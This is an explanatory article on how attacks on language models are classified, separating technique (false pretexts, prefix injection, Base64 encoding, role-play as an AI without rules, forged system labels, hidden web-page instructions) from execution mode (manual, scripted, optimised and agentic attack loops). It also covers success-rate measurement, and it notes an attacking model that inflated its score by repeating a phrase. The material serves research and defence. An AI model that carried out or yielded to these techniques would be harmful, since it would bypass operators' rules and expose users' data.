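# Taxonomies of attacks on language models: separating technique from delivery

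## Terms for describing an attack on a language model

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text. In many products it can also take actions, such as sending an email, querying a database or booking a flight. An attack on a language model is an input written to make the model do or reveal something its developer or operator has prohibited. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have published dozens of schemes for classifying such attacks. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reviews 44 of these schemes, which contain 1,488 categories in all, and describes a field without a shared vocabulary. Some schemes sort attacks by the route into the model, some by what the attacker wants, and some by how the attacker generated the text.

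Suppose a shop runs a customer service chatbot that is instructed never to give out customers' addresses. A man tells it that he works for the shop's auditors and needs one customer's address to close a file by the end of the day. The chatbot refuses. He rewords the story a few times and gets the address on his fourth attempt. A week later, someone else puts the same story into a short program. The program swaps in other job titles, deadlines and phrasings, sends 300 versions to the chatbot overnight, and saves any reply that contains an address.

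Both attackers told the chatbot the same lie, so their attacks share one entry in a list sorted by what the text does to the model, but have separate entries in a list sorted by how the attackers worked. Either list is usable, but a single list with entries for both "false pretext" and "automated attack" is a problem because the overnight attack belongs under both. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which studied the logs of Crucible, a platform for practice attacks, makes the same distinction between "attack execution methods" and "attack techniques".

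### Context, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A model's context is all the text it works from when it produces a reply. Damianakis and Psounis write it as a triple ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, in which the operator sets out the model's job and its rules, *u* is the user's message, and *d* is data such as retrieved documents, web pages or the output of a tool. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the model receives all three as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Only special markers show where each part begins, and nothing in the architecture keeps the operator's rules separate from the text of a stranger's email.

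The restrictions on a model come from two places. Its developer gives it safety training, a later stage of training that teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. The operator of a product then adds rules in the system prompt, like the shop's rule about addresses.

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target and its goal. It attacks the model's safety training to get content that the model has learned to refuse. They define prompt injection by how it works. The attacker's text enters the context alongside an operator's or user's instructions and overrides them, because the model fails to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted input. Many attacks are both, but some fit only one definition. Making a translation tool write harmless computer code is only an injection, because it breaks only the operator's rule. If a model has no system prompt,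 there is no instruction to override, so using role-play to get dangerous advice from it is only a jailbreak.

Other authors put the boundary elsewhere. Hofer and colleagues distinguish the two terms by the attacker's objective. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" in which the user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output. The definitions of Damianakis and Psounis have the advantage of explaining why the terms overlap. One term names a goal and the other a mechanism, so a single attack can satisfy both.

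Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and writes the overriding text into the conversation, as both people did with the shop's chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in a source such as a web page or an email, which the model later reads while handling an innocent user's unrelated request. In *About the APE Taxonomy*, the security company HiddenLayer objects that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all. Depending on who is speaking, it can mean a delivery mechanism, a technique, a model's behaviour, an attacker's objective or an impact, and none of these meanings specifies whether a person or a program carried out the attack.

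### Six things to record about an attack

Six terms between them describe the two attacks on the shop.

The *technique* is how the attack text is meant to get the model to comply, regardless of what the attacker requests or how the text was produced. Examples include giving a false pretext and disguising the request in a cipher.

The *execution mode* is how the attacker finds and runs the attack. In manual mode, a person writes each attempt and decides what to try next. In scripted mode, a program sends prepared or randomly varied attempts without adapting to the replies. In optimised mode, a fixed algorithm uses feedback from a model to choose the next attempt. In agentic mode, an AI agent plans the attack and chooses or writes the techniques and search procedures itself.

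The *channel* is the route by which the text reaches the model, such as the user's message, a web page or a tool's output. The *goal* is what the attacker wants the model to do or reveal. *Access* is what the attacker can see of the target. It ranges from the target's replies alone, to the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, to its full weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The *budget* is the limit on the attacker's attempts, computing power, money or time.

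| | Typed attack | Overnight attack |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | False pretext | False pretext |
| Execution mode | Manual | Scripted |
| Channel | User's message | User's message |
| Goal | A customer's address | A customer's address |
| Access | Replies only | Replies only |
| Budget | 4 attempts, a few minutes | 300 attempts, one night |

The execution mode and budget rows both differ, with the program making 75 times as many attempts. Because scripts can repeat attempts with little effort, execution mode and budget tend to vary together, so isolating the script's own contribution requires holding the number of attempts fixed.

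### Two meanings of "delivery"

Many authors would say that the two attacks differ in "delivery". Others would say that the delivery was identical.

"Delivery" sometimes means the channel through which an attack reaches the model. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a security benchmark for the models inside AI agents, states that attack vectors "describe how an attack is delivered" and sorts them into direct and indirect. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) includes in its formal notation a function called "Deliver", which passes the attack text through a direct or an indirect interface. Damianakis and Psounis use delivery more broadly, to cover everything about how the text reaches the model, including whether it arrives as writing, image or sound and how it is spread over several turns of conversation. They list the search method, meaning how the attacker found or generated the text, separately.

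In the other usage, delivery means execution. Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing applications built on language models, splits an attack into a plugin, which generates the harmful request, and a strategy. According to Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*, strategies "determine how these inputs are delivered". The listed strategies include a program that tries many variations in parallel and an attacking agent that remembers what it has tried. They also include two techniques, Base64 encoding (rewriting text as a string of letters, digits and symbols) and academic framing. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* combines the two terms, defining strategies as "Techniques used to deliver these payloads to the target".

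"Delivery" means different things in *Breaking Agent Backbones* and in Promptfoo. If a program writes 300 versions of a hidden instruction and plants them on web pages, *Breaking Agent Backbones* calls the delivery "indirect", while Promptfoo uses "delivery" for the program's procedure for producing variations. Two teams that each reported results "by delivery method" could therefore be reporting on different properties of the same attacks. The terms "channel" and "execution mode" avoid this ambiguity.

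### Red teaming, threat models and success rates

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission or for research, to find out how it fails. OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation contrasts it with ordinary evaluation, which measures whether a system behaves as intended. The result may be a single troubling example. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and observes that red teams increasingly produce numbers as well.

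Any number reported for an attack needs a threat model, which states who might attack, with what goal, access and budget, and what would count as success. Chouldechova and colleagues formalise the threat model for jailbreaks in three parts: the criteria for success, a distribution over the goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, including its constraints and resources. In Hofer and colleagues' threat model for indirect injection, the attacker can write to an email, document or web page that an AI agent will retrieve, and knows how the agent's system is built, but controls neither the user's request nor the system prompt. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's chosen action, which a program checks by inspecting the state of the test environment after the attack.

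The usual number is the attack success rate. The name misleads, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because the figure is a share of goals met and not of attacks that worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the common version. Take *n* goals and allow up to *K* attempts at each. A judge, which may be a person or a program, marks every reply as a success or a failure, and then

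attack success rate = (goals with at least one successful attempt) / *n*.

The chance of success depends heavily on *K*, the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If every version of the auditor story has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 4% with four attempts and about 95% with 300, although no single message is more persuasive. The formula fits the overnight program better than the man at the keyboard, who changed his story in response to each refusal.

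An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate averaged 96.0% over three models when the judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7% when another language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing answers. In many of the "successes" they examined on one model, the reply only translated the request back into English.

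### Taxonomies, axes and three kinds of independence

A taxonomy is a scheme that sorts things into named classes by a stated rule. An axis is one question asked about every item, together with the permitted answers, called values. For example, "By what channel did the text arrive?" is an axis, and "user's message" and "web page" are two of its values. A taxonomy may have one axis or several. *Breaking Agent Backbones* combines two axes, whether the attack arrives directly or indirectly and which capability it targets (the agent's messages, its tools, or both), to get six types of attack.

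The choice of axes matters in practice because people build tests from taxonomies. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports from its own work on jailbreaks that the taxonomy determines which attacks a benchmark covers and in what proportions.

Authors who use several axes often call them "independent" or "orthogonal". The words can mean at least three things, each illustrated here with technique and execution mode.

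*Logical independence* means that every combination of values is possible.

| | Manual | Scripted |
|---|---|---|
| False pretext | A person types the auditor story | A program sends 300 versions of the auditor story |
| Disguised text | A person writes the request in a simple cipher | A program sends the request in 50 different ciphers |

All four cells are filled, so these values are logically independent. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) uses "orthogonal" in this sense when it classifies attacks in two ways and notes that an attack counted as a jailbreak in one classification may appear under service disruption in the other. Hofer and colleagues use the word the same way when they describe "two orthogonal axes" of attacker capability: access to the model and knowledge of the user's exact task. They covered all four combinations by running one attack that needs the model's weights and one that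 needs only its replies, each with and without knowledge of the task.

Two terms are not logically independent if even one combination of them is impossible. Greedy Coordinate Gradient needs a model's weights because it uses the model's internals to calculate which token change would help most, so it cannot run against a model that shows only its replies. Hofer and colleagues could try it on OpenAI's GPT-5 only indirectly, by reusing strings they had optimised on other models.

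*Statistical independence* concerns which combinations turn up in practice. Here is an invented log of 200 attacks:

| | Manual | Scripted |
|---|---|---|
| False pretext | 80 | 20 |
| Disguised text | 20 | 80 |

Each row and each column contains 100 attacks, so every cell would hold 50 if the rows and columns were independent. In this log, scripts sent 80 of the 100 disguises but only 20 of the 100 pretexts, so comparing the success of pretexts and disguises here largely means comparing manual attacks with scripted ones.

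*Absence of interaction* concerns effects: the difference that execution makes is the same whatever the technique. These invented success rates fail that test.

| | Manual | Scripted |
|---|---|---|
| False pretext | 10% | 40% |
| Disguised text | 10% | 15% |

Scripting adds 30 percentage points to the pretext and 5 to the disguise, so its effect depends on the technique. A claim that there is no interaction also needs a stated scale, because a rise from 10% to 20% equals a rise from 30% to 40% in percentage points, but the first doubles the rate and the second increases it by a third.

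The three tables have the same four cells, and every combination remains possible, so technique and execution mode are logically independent even where the log is unbalanced and the effects differ. This is enough to justify giving each its own column, but not to justify treating a sample of real attacks as balanced, or estimating the danger of a scripted disguise by adding a standard allowance for scripting to the manual rate. An experimenter can remove the clustering by running equal numbers of attacks in every cell, but the interaction would remain because it comes from how the model responds.

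## Technique: what the attack does to the model

The auditor story told to the shop's chatbot contains a claimed job, a stated purpose and a deadline. Whether these count as one technique or three depends on the criterion for telling techniques apart. Researchers have used at least four: the level of language the attack manipulates, the weakness in training it exploits, the defence it gets past, and the part of the text it changes.

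### Levels of language

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) borrows its classes from linguistics. Orthographic techniques alter the script or encoding, for instance by writing the request in Base64. Lexical techniques rely on particular words or strings. Morpho-syntactic techniques exploit sentence structure, as when the attacker leaves a sentence unfinished for the model to complete. Semantic techniques, such as a plain order to ignore earlier instructions, work through meaning. Pragmatic techniques, such as pleading and role-play, depend on context beyond the literal meaning.

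They separate technique from what they call intent, the attacker's goal: leaking information, producing prohibited content or degrading the model's performance. They describe the two as "orthogonal dimensions" in the sense of logical independence, since one technique can cause several harms and several techniques can cause the same harm. They also distinguish intended harm from actual harm, because an attack meant to leak a system prompt may instead make the model stop answering.

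The levels are harder to separate from each other. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that even an encoded request depends on the model understanding the decoded meaning, so they call an attack semantic only when meaning plays the largest role. This requires a judgement about the whole attack, and the same attack can be judged differently. When they sort another paper's attacks into their levels, they list "poems" and "style injection" under both orthographic and pragmatic techniques. They allow an attack to combine techniques, but the double listing does not show which words led to each label.

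### Failures of safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an answer to a prohibited prompt *P* by submitting a modified prompt *P′*. To explain why the modification works, it proposes two ways in which safety training fails.

Wei and colleagues call one way that safety training fails *competing objectives*. A model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the other two. In "prefix injection", the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, harmless sentence. The model complies because its training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the text it learned from, so it goes on to answer the prohibited question. When the researchers replaced the opening with a simple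 greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. A related attack bans apologies and the usual vocabulary of refusal. When they inverted these rules, the attack produced no prohibited answers. These controls indicate that the attacks depend on the content of the added instructions.

*Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. A large model learns to read Base64 from its general training data, but its safety training probably contains no Base64 requests, so it can understand one without having learned to refuse it. In the tests, encoding the request helped the attack more than asking for an encoded answer, and doing both worked best.

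Attacks designed around these two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests that Wei and colleagues took from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. The models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, date from 2023, but researchers still use the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis about failures that remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually. Its hypothesis is that the combination falls outside what safety training covered.

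Defining technique by failure mode has two drawbacks. The categories are coarse, since a cipher, a translation and a list of distracting tasks all count as mismatched generalisation. The definition also depends on a cause inside the model, which cannot be identified from the attack text alone. In the Base64 attack, for example, Wei and colleagues suggest that encoded output helps because the partly written reply steers the model away from refusing, and prefix injection exploits the same property. A single attack can therefore draw on both failure modes, and only an experiment can show how much each contributes.

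### Defence layers

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* defines a technique by the defence that would stop it. Its "instructional" attacks would fail against a model that always prioritised its instructions correctly. "Persuasion" would fail against safety training that resisted social manipulation, and "obfuscation" against a model that decoded every representation perfectly. "Cross-modal" attacks would fail if safety measures covered images and sound as well as they cover text, and "indirect injection" if the model perfectly distinguished the privileges of system, user and external data. The last class, "model internals", requires architectural defences.

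This helps defenders, because they can see from the label what to build. But it mixes technique with other properties of the attack. Cross-modal and indirect injection describe channels, and some attacks on model internals require access to the weights. A false pretext typed into a chat has to get past the model's safety training. If the attacker hides the same pretext in a web page, it also has to get past the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* treats such attacks as compounds of two techniques, even though the pretext hasn't changed.

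Two experts independently classified 115 attacks and chose the same combination of target and technique for 86.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.84. At the finest level of the taxonomy, which has 507 entries, kappa fell to 0.70. Two language models also classified a set of 200 attacks. They most often disagreed about whether an attack was persuasion or obfuscation, and whether it was an instructional attack or obfuscation. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* calls its categories "design choices, not natural kinds".

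The four definitions give different names to the same attacks. The last row belongs to PIAtlas, the taxonomy of Damianakis and Psounis.

| Source | A technique is defined by | Request written in Base64 | Role-play as an AI without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Level of language | Orthographic | Pragmatic |
| Wei and colleagues | Failure of safety training | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives |
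| *Talk is (Not) Cheap* | Defence bypassed | Obfuscation | Persuasion |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Part of the text changed | Obfuscation | Scenario framing |

### PIAtlas: six parts of the text

Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks by what they call construction, meaning how the attacker built the text. They leave out the goal, the delivery and the search method, so construction is close to what "technique" means here.

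They start by holding the request fixed, for example a request for a customer's address, and ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They describe the model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, each based on a different part of the text. Changing any one of these parts is a way to subvert the model, so each part gives a class of technique.

| Decision attributed to the model | Part of the text it reads | Class | Techniques |
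|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Its legibility | Obfuscation | 8 |
| Attribute it to a source | The apparent source | Structural spoofing | 5 |
| Recognise an instruction and rank it against others | The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation | 7 |
| Weigh the reasons for complying | The reason given | Social engineering | 7 |
| Judge the request in its situation | The world or role described | Scenario framing | 4 |
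| Choose the form of the response | The constraints on the response | Output coercion | 3 |

*Instruction manipulation* covers a bare command and everything an attacker can do to the command itself: cancel earlier instructions, mark the new one as important, insert it among the steps of the user's task, or make it take effect only when a later condition holds. It exploits the model's training to follow instructions and its weak ability to tell authorised instructions from other text.

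*Structural spoofing* imitates the format that marks who is speaking. The attacker forges a system label, an earlier conversation turn or a tool result. Models learn to trust this format during their later training, so they give the forged text the authority of the source it imitates.

In *obfuscation*, the attacker changes the form of an instruction but keeps its meaning, for example by encoding it, misspelling it, translating it, splitting it into pieces or burying it in irrelevant material. The model can still read the text, but filters often examine only plain English. Safety training also includes few encoded or reworded examples, which is another case of mismatched generalisation.

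*Social engineering* uses ordinary prose to give the model a reason to comply. The reason may be the speaker's authority, an emergency, a legitimate purpose or the claim that everyone else does it. Damianakis and Psounis attribute its success to models' trained helpfulness and to a susceptibility to social pressure that models inherit from human writing.

*Scenario framing* replaces the situation in which the model judges the request. The attacker tells the model that it is a character without rules, a simulated computer or a player in a game. A model's safe behaviour is tied to the assistant role that its later training establishes, but the model is also good at playing other roles.

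*Output coercion*, which includes prefix injection, puts a hard constraint on the reply by dictating its opening, banning refusals or demanding a rigid format. A model writes its reply one token at a time and tends to continue what it has begun.

The classes contain 34 techniques, each of which is one way to change the part that its class covers. For example, social engineering is divided by the principle of persuasion, and structural spoofing by the trusted element that the attacker imitates. To count as a technique, a construction must be visible in the text and not already covered by an existing technique. It must also change its part without changing the request, delivery or search method, and it must act on the model, not only on a human reader or a separate detector. An instruction to hide an action from the user doesn't count, because it is part of the attacker's request.

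The 131 sub-techniques are recognisable forms that techniques take in published attacks, such as Morse code for encoding. Damianakis and Psounis offer them as illustrations and expect the list to grow. They regard the lists of techniques for structural spoofing, scenario framing and output coercion as closed, because each covers the parts of a fixed object, such as the elements that mark a speaker. The lists for social engineering and instruction manipulation stay open because someone could always invent another way to persuade or to phrase an order.

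### Labels for pieces of text

Each label applies to a span, the shortest stretch of text that changes one part. An attack usually contains several spans, so it can have several labels. Labeling spans avoids the need to decide which property of an attack matters most, which Rao and colleagues do.

In the auditor story, the request for the address is a plain command, the simplest form of instruction manipulation. The other three techniques are social engineering. The claimed job is an authority claim, the need to close a file is a pretext, and the deadline adds urgency. By these rules the story contains four techniques from two classes, and "false pretext" is shorthand for most of them.

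An annotator first checks for encoded text, because the other tests apply to the decoded instruction. The tests for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing and social engineering follow, in that order. Instruction manipulation comes last and applies even when no other technique does, since every injection gives some instruction. Nearly every attack therefore gets this label, which does little to distinguish one from another.

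Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen published benchmarks. A template is an attack text with the attacker's specific request replaced by a placeholder. The median template combines two classes and three techniques, 77% use one or two classes, and none uses more than five. They conclude that attacks are compositions but that "the stack is shallow".

That conclusion fits the benchmarks better than it fits determined attackers. One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the templates by placing 400 tool names in the same five wrappers, and none of these templates uses more than two classes. Without ASB, about 59% of the remaining templates use one or two classes, based on the published counts. The researchers also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and revised their attempts against its defences.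 Only 23% of those used one or two classes.

### Agreement on the labels

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, assigned the labels and quoted the words that supported each one. To check them, the first author labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's labels or the records' sources. Agreement, measured by micro-F1, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Micro-F1 pools all the labels and combines the share of the model's labels that the author also gave with the share of the author's labels that the model also gave, so 1 is a complete match.

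Instruction manipulation, the near-universal class, hardly inflates the result, since the published counts still give about 0.96 for the other five classes without it. The technique score looks weaker when whole records are compared. The model and the author assigned identical sets of classes to 87.3% of records but identical sets of techniques to only 56%, because most records carry several techniques and a single difference prevents a match. That noise matters to anyone studying a single technique, such as urgency. The model also assigned obfuscation and social engineering somewhat more often than the author did.

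The scores show that a language model, given the written rules, applies them much as one of the people who wrote them does. They do not show that two outsiders would agree with each other, since there was no second human annotator. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* has better evidence on that question, although its task was different. Its experts placed each attack in a single cell, whereas PIAtlas allows any number of labels. Agreement also cannot show that a labelled span is the reason an attack worked. Two people could agree that a message claims authority even if the model would have complied without the claim.

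### Hard cases

**Claimed authority.** An attacker who claims in prose to be the system administrator is using social engineering, because he gives the model a reason to comply. If he instead puts a forged system label in front of the request, he is using structural spoofing, because he changes the request's apparent source. In the check, the model and the author never swapped these two categories. Separating trusted from untrusted text by its structure addresses the forged label, while the prose claim calls for checking the person's authority outside the conversation. Some attacks use both techniques. One template in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, contains a prose claim to be the user, inside a tag that presents the message as a notice to the model.

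**Gradual escalation.** In a "crescendo" attack, the attacker begins with harmless questions and moves towards the prohibited one over several turns. Damianakis and Psounis classify this as commitment, the persuasion technique that relies on consistency with an earlier agreement. They label each turn separately and treat the arrangement of turns as delivery, which is awkward because the escalation lies in the arrangement. An annotator who sees only the opening turn has no reason to label it as more than a plain question. To recognise commitment, the annotator needs the conversation so far, which the scheme partly assigns to delivery.

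Some attacks add a **meaningless suffix**, a string of apparently random tokens that an optimising program has found. Rao and colleagues call this lexical. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* classifies the finished string as obfuscation and lists the search method separately. Damianakis and Psounis also classify the string by its surface form, usually as a "non-semantic sequence" within obfuscation. Classifying by form keeps technique separate from execution mode, since the string would get the same label if a person had typed it.

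But the obfuscation label does not describe well what the string does to the model. Obfuscation is supposed to disguise an instruction's form while preserving its meaning, and the request beside the suffix may be in plain English. Damianakis and Psounis add that Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string that forces the model to begin its response agreeably, which is the effect of output coercion. The string therefore looks like obfuscation but acts like output coercion, and a reader cannot classify it from the text alone.

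**Hidden text.** An instruction in an HTML comment, or in white letters on a white page, is invisible to a human reviewer but reaches the model as ordinary text. PIAtlas counts this hiding as delivery, as part of the channel. It counts invisible Unicode characters as obfuscation, because they change what the model receives. The rule is consistent, but it excludes from technique much of what makes real attacks succeed. In many of the thirteen disclosed incidents that Damianakis and Psounis analysed, the clever part was the delivery. Researchers took over the AI browser Comet with a plain instruction placed behind a spoiler tag on Reddit.

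Obfuscation is also hard to classify by its effect on the model. If an encoded request succeeds only because a separate filter missed it, the encoding has not changed the model's willingness to comply. The same text might get past a filter in one product and the model's safety training in another, but it would have the same label in both.

### Are the six decisions discovered or stipulated?

Damianakis and Psounis largely stipulated the six steps, reasoning from how developers train and prompt models, how models imitate human text, and known attacks. They did not observe the steps inside a model. They describe the result as a simplified model of behaviour, "not of its architecture", and call the number six a heuristic.

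They defend the six-part scheme with three arguments. First, they argue that the six parts seem to cover everything an attacker can change, and report that no category in the earlier schemes they reviewed required a seventh. This support is weaker than it sounds because they had already set delivery, goal and search method aside, so a category that fits none of the six can be placed outside the scheme instead of counting against it. Second, they write one request in six ways to show that each part can change while the other five stay the same. This shows that the parts are logically independent in the text, but a model could still process two of them together. Third, they argue that six is a useful level of detail, but concede that merging social engineering with scenario framing would also make sense.

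One experiment bears on whether the classes correspond to anything outside the labels. Damianakis and Psounis ran the 4,663 benchmark templates through an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, and then clustered the results without using any labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters agreed with the technique labels at 0.51 when the embedding model was instructed to represent rhetorical strategy, and at 0.36 without that instruction. Grouping the templates by benchmark alone scored 0.40.

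Some of the structure can be recovered from the text, but much of it may reflect each benchmark's writing style. Templates that used the same techniques but came from different benchmarks shared a cluster in only 0.2% of pairs, compared with 4.8% of random pairs. If the clusters followed technique regardless of wording, the first figure should have been higher than the second. Even a perfect match between clusters and techniques would only describe the text, and would not show what a model does with it when attacked.

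This uncertainty does little harm to the separation of technique from execution mode. An annotator applies the tests for each class to the words of the attack, and does not need to know whether a person or a program wrote it or to believe in the six decisions. The uncertainty matters more when someone uses the classes to explain why an attack succeeded.

Damianakis and Psounis would add a class to the list if an attack worked through a mechanism that no existing class covers, could not be expressed as a technique of an existing class, recurred in at least three independent sources or incidents, and called for a distinct kind of defence. They would merge two classes if one class could express all the other's techniques without changing how they work, or if models turned out to read both parts in a single decision. Showing that models make a single decision would require experiments, such as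 testing whether training a model to resist false claims of authority also makes it resist fictional settings.

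## Execution: how the attack is found and run

Computer security had a separate axis for execution long before anyone attacked a language model. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) proposed a shared vocabulary so that teams investigating break-ins could pool their records. They describe an attack as a sequence in which the attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action against a target and achieves an unauthorised result. The vulnerability column records whether the weakness came from a system's design, implementation or configuration. The tool column records the means of exploiting it. Its eight entries include a typed command, a script or program, an autonomous agent and a toolkit.

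If two people exploit the same badly configured server, one by typing commands and the other with a script, their records can differ only in the tool column. Howard and Longstaff remark that authors who list methods of attack are often listing tools. They also object to flat lists of terms because the entries overlap. A virus can contain a logic bomb, which is code that waits for some condition before doing damage, so an incident involving both belongs under two entries.

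The categories in the tool column also overlap. Toolkits contain scripts, and someone has to type a command to start a script, so Howard and Longstaff record only the most sophisticated tool in use. Their "information exchange" category includes talking a person into revealing something, which would count as a technique if used against a language model. Their "autonomous agents" are viruses and worms, which spread on their own but follow fixed instructions, so they are closer to scripted mode than to an AI agent.

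Mirkovic and Reiher (2004), in *A Taxonomy of DDoS Attack and DDoS Defense Mechanisms*, classify distributed denial-of-service attacks by "degree of automation" and, separately, by the weakness they exploit. In these attacks, many computers send traffic to a victim until its legitimate users can no longer get through. Some attacks exploit a particular rule or bug, such as a protocol that makes a server reserve memory for every connection anyone begins to open. Others send more traffic than the victim can handle.

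Mirkovic and Reiher judge an attack's automation phase by phase. The attacker scans for vulnerable machines to recruit, exploits the vulnerability, infects the machines with attack code, and uses them against the victim. In a manual attack, a person does all of this. In a semi-automatic attack, programs handle the first three phases, but a person still chooses the victim, the starting time and the duration. In an automatic attack, the code already contains those choices, and the attacker gives one command at the start. Four phases that can each be manual or automated allow 16 combinations, of which the taxonomy names three. Mirkovic and Reiher acknowledge this and accept it because they think most of the other combinations are unlikely.

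Their semi-automatic class separates preparing an attack from using it. Attacks on language models divide the same way when someone finds the attack text first and sends it later.

### A loop of four steps

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe human and automated attacks on language models as the same loop. The attacker *proposes* candidate texts, *scores* how well each worked, *selects* the most promising, and *updates* whatever produces the next candidates. They used human, search, reinforcement-learning and gradient versions of the loop to attack twelve published defences.

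A person writes or edits a message, reads the reply, keeps the wording that came closest to working and thinks about what to change. The man who got the customer's address on his fourth attempt worked this way. A search program makes new candidates by altering earlier ones and keeps a pool of the best. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model writes the candidates and receives a reward based on the target's behaviour. Training then adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it writes more texts like the well-rewarded ones. Gradient search methods, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, use gradients to choose which token changes to test, then carry the best one into the next round.

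How much these attackers can learn depends on the score. If the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded, every candidate has the same score until one succeeds, so the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Nasr and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no score essentially reduces the search to random guessing. In their search program, a second language model therefore rated each result from 1 to 10, and the attacking model also received the target's output.

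An attacker can raise a graded score without getting any closer to the goal. In one reinforcement-learning run, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised the score because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score was little evidence of how well the defence under test worked.

### The four modes

The execution modes differ in who or what performs the four steps.

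| Step | Manual | Scripted | Optimised | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | A person writes each attempt | A program reads attempts from a list or varies them at random | An algorithm generates attempts from earlier results | An AI agent writes attempts, or writes a program that generates them |
| Score | The person reads the reply, sometimes with an automatic verdict | A program marks the replies, often after the run | A program or judge model | A program, a judge model or the agent |
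| Select | The person | A program saves the successes | A fixed rule | A fixed rule or the agent |
| Update | The person changes approach | Nothing changes | A fixed rule changes the candidates | The agent can change the techniques and the search procedure |

Three questions are enough to classify most attacks. The first is whether a person writes each attempt in light of the replies so far. If so, the attack is manual. If a program generates the attempts, the second question is whether earlier replies affect later attempts. If they don't, the attack is scripted. If they do, the third question is whether the attacking system can change how it searches during the attack, for instance by inventing a technique or rewriting the search program. If it can, the attack is agentic; otherwise, it is optimised.

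Under this test, an attack is not agentic just because it has a language model inside the loop. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a language model rewrites the attack after seeing the target's response. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) does the same along several branches and drops the weak ones. Both count as optimised because their designers fixed the procedure in advance. Reinforcement learning also counts as optimised, because it changes the attacking model's weights but not the training procedure.

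*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic" more broadly, to mean a predefined process that coordinates several roles or tools, with memory, over repeated calls to a language model. It counts PAIR among the agentic systems with hand-designed workflows. Anyone comparing success rates for two "agentic" attacks therefore needs to know what each agent was free to change.

An attacker's access restricts the choice of particular methods more than the choice of mode. Manual attackers need only the target's replies, although contestants in a competition run by Nasr and colleagues could also see the target's reasoning and tool use. A scripted attacker who plants text on web pages may see nothing. Optimised attacks vary most in the access they need. Gradient search normally needs the weights, some other algorithms need output probabilities, and a search guided by a language model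 can work from replies alone. An agent can also work from replies alone, and if it has the weights, it can write and run its own gradient search.

A manual attack mostly uses a person's time. A scripted attack uses many attempts, which are easy to make unless the target limits them. Optimised and agentic attacks also require computing gradients or calling the attacking and judging models.

### Systems that automate the loop

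PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, can run a simple scripted attack. It takes a list of prompts, passes each one through converters that rewrite the text, sends the results and scores the replies. A converter might encode the text in Base64 or translate it, and users can stack converters, according to PyRIT's documentation. If a tester has 100 requests and ten converters, applying two different converters in every possible order gives 90 versions of each request, or 9,000 messages. A program can send them all, or pick versions at random until the budget runs out. Either way, no reply affects any later message.

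*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a report by Microsoft's red team (2025), credits PyRIT with moving the team from fully manual probing to work supported by automation. It adds that sending the same message many times helps to estimate how often a failure occurs, because a model can answer the same text differently each time.

Optimised attacks can take many queries. Nasr and colleagues report that Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a 20-token suffix. Their own search program replaces the gradient with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. At each step, a controller picks some past attempts, partly at random and partly from the best so far, and gives them to Gemini with their scores. Gemini writes eight new candidates, and the program tests each one on the target.

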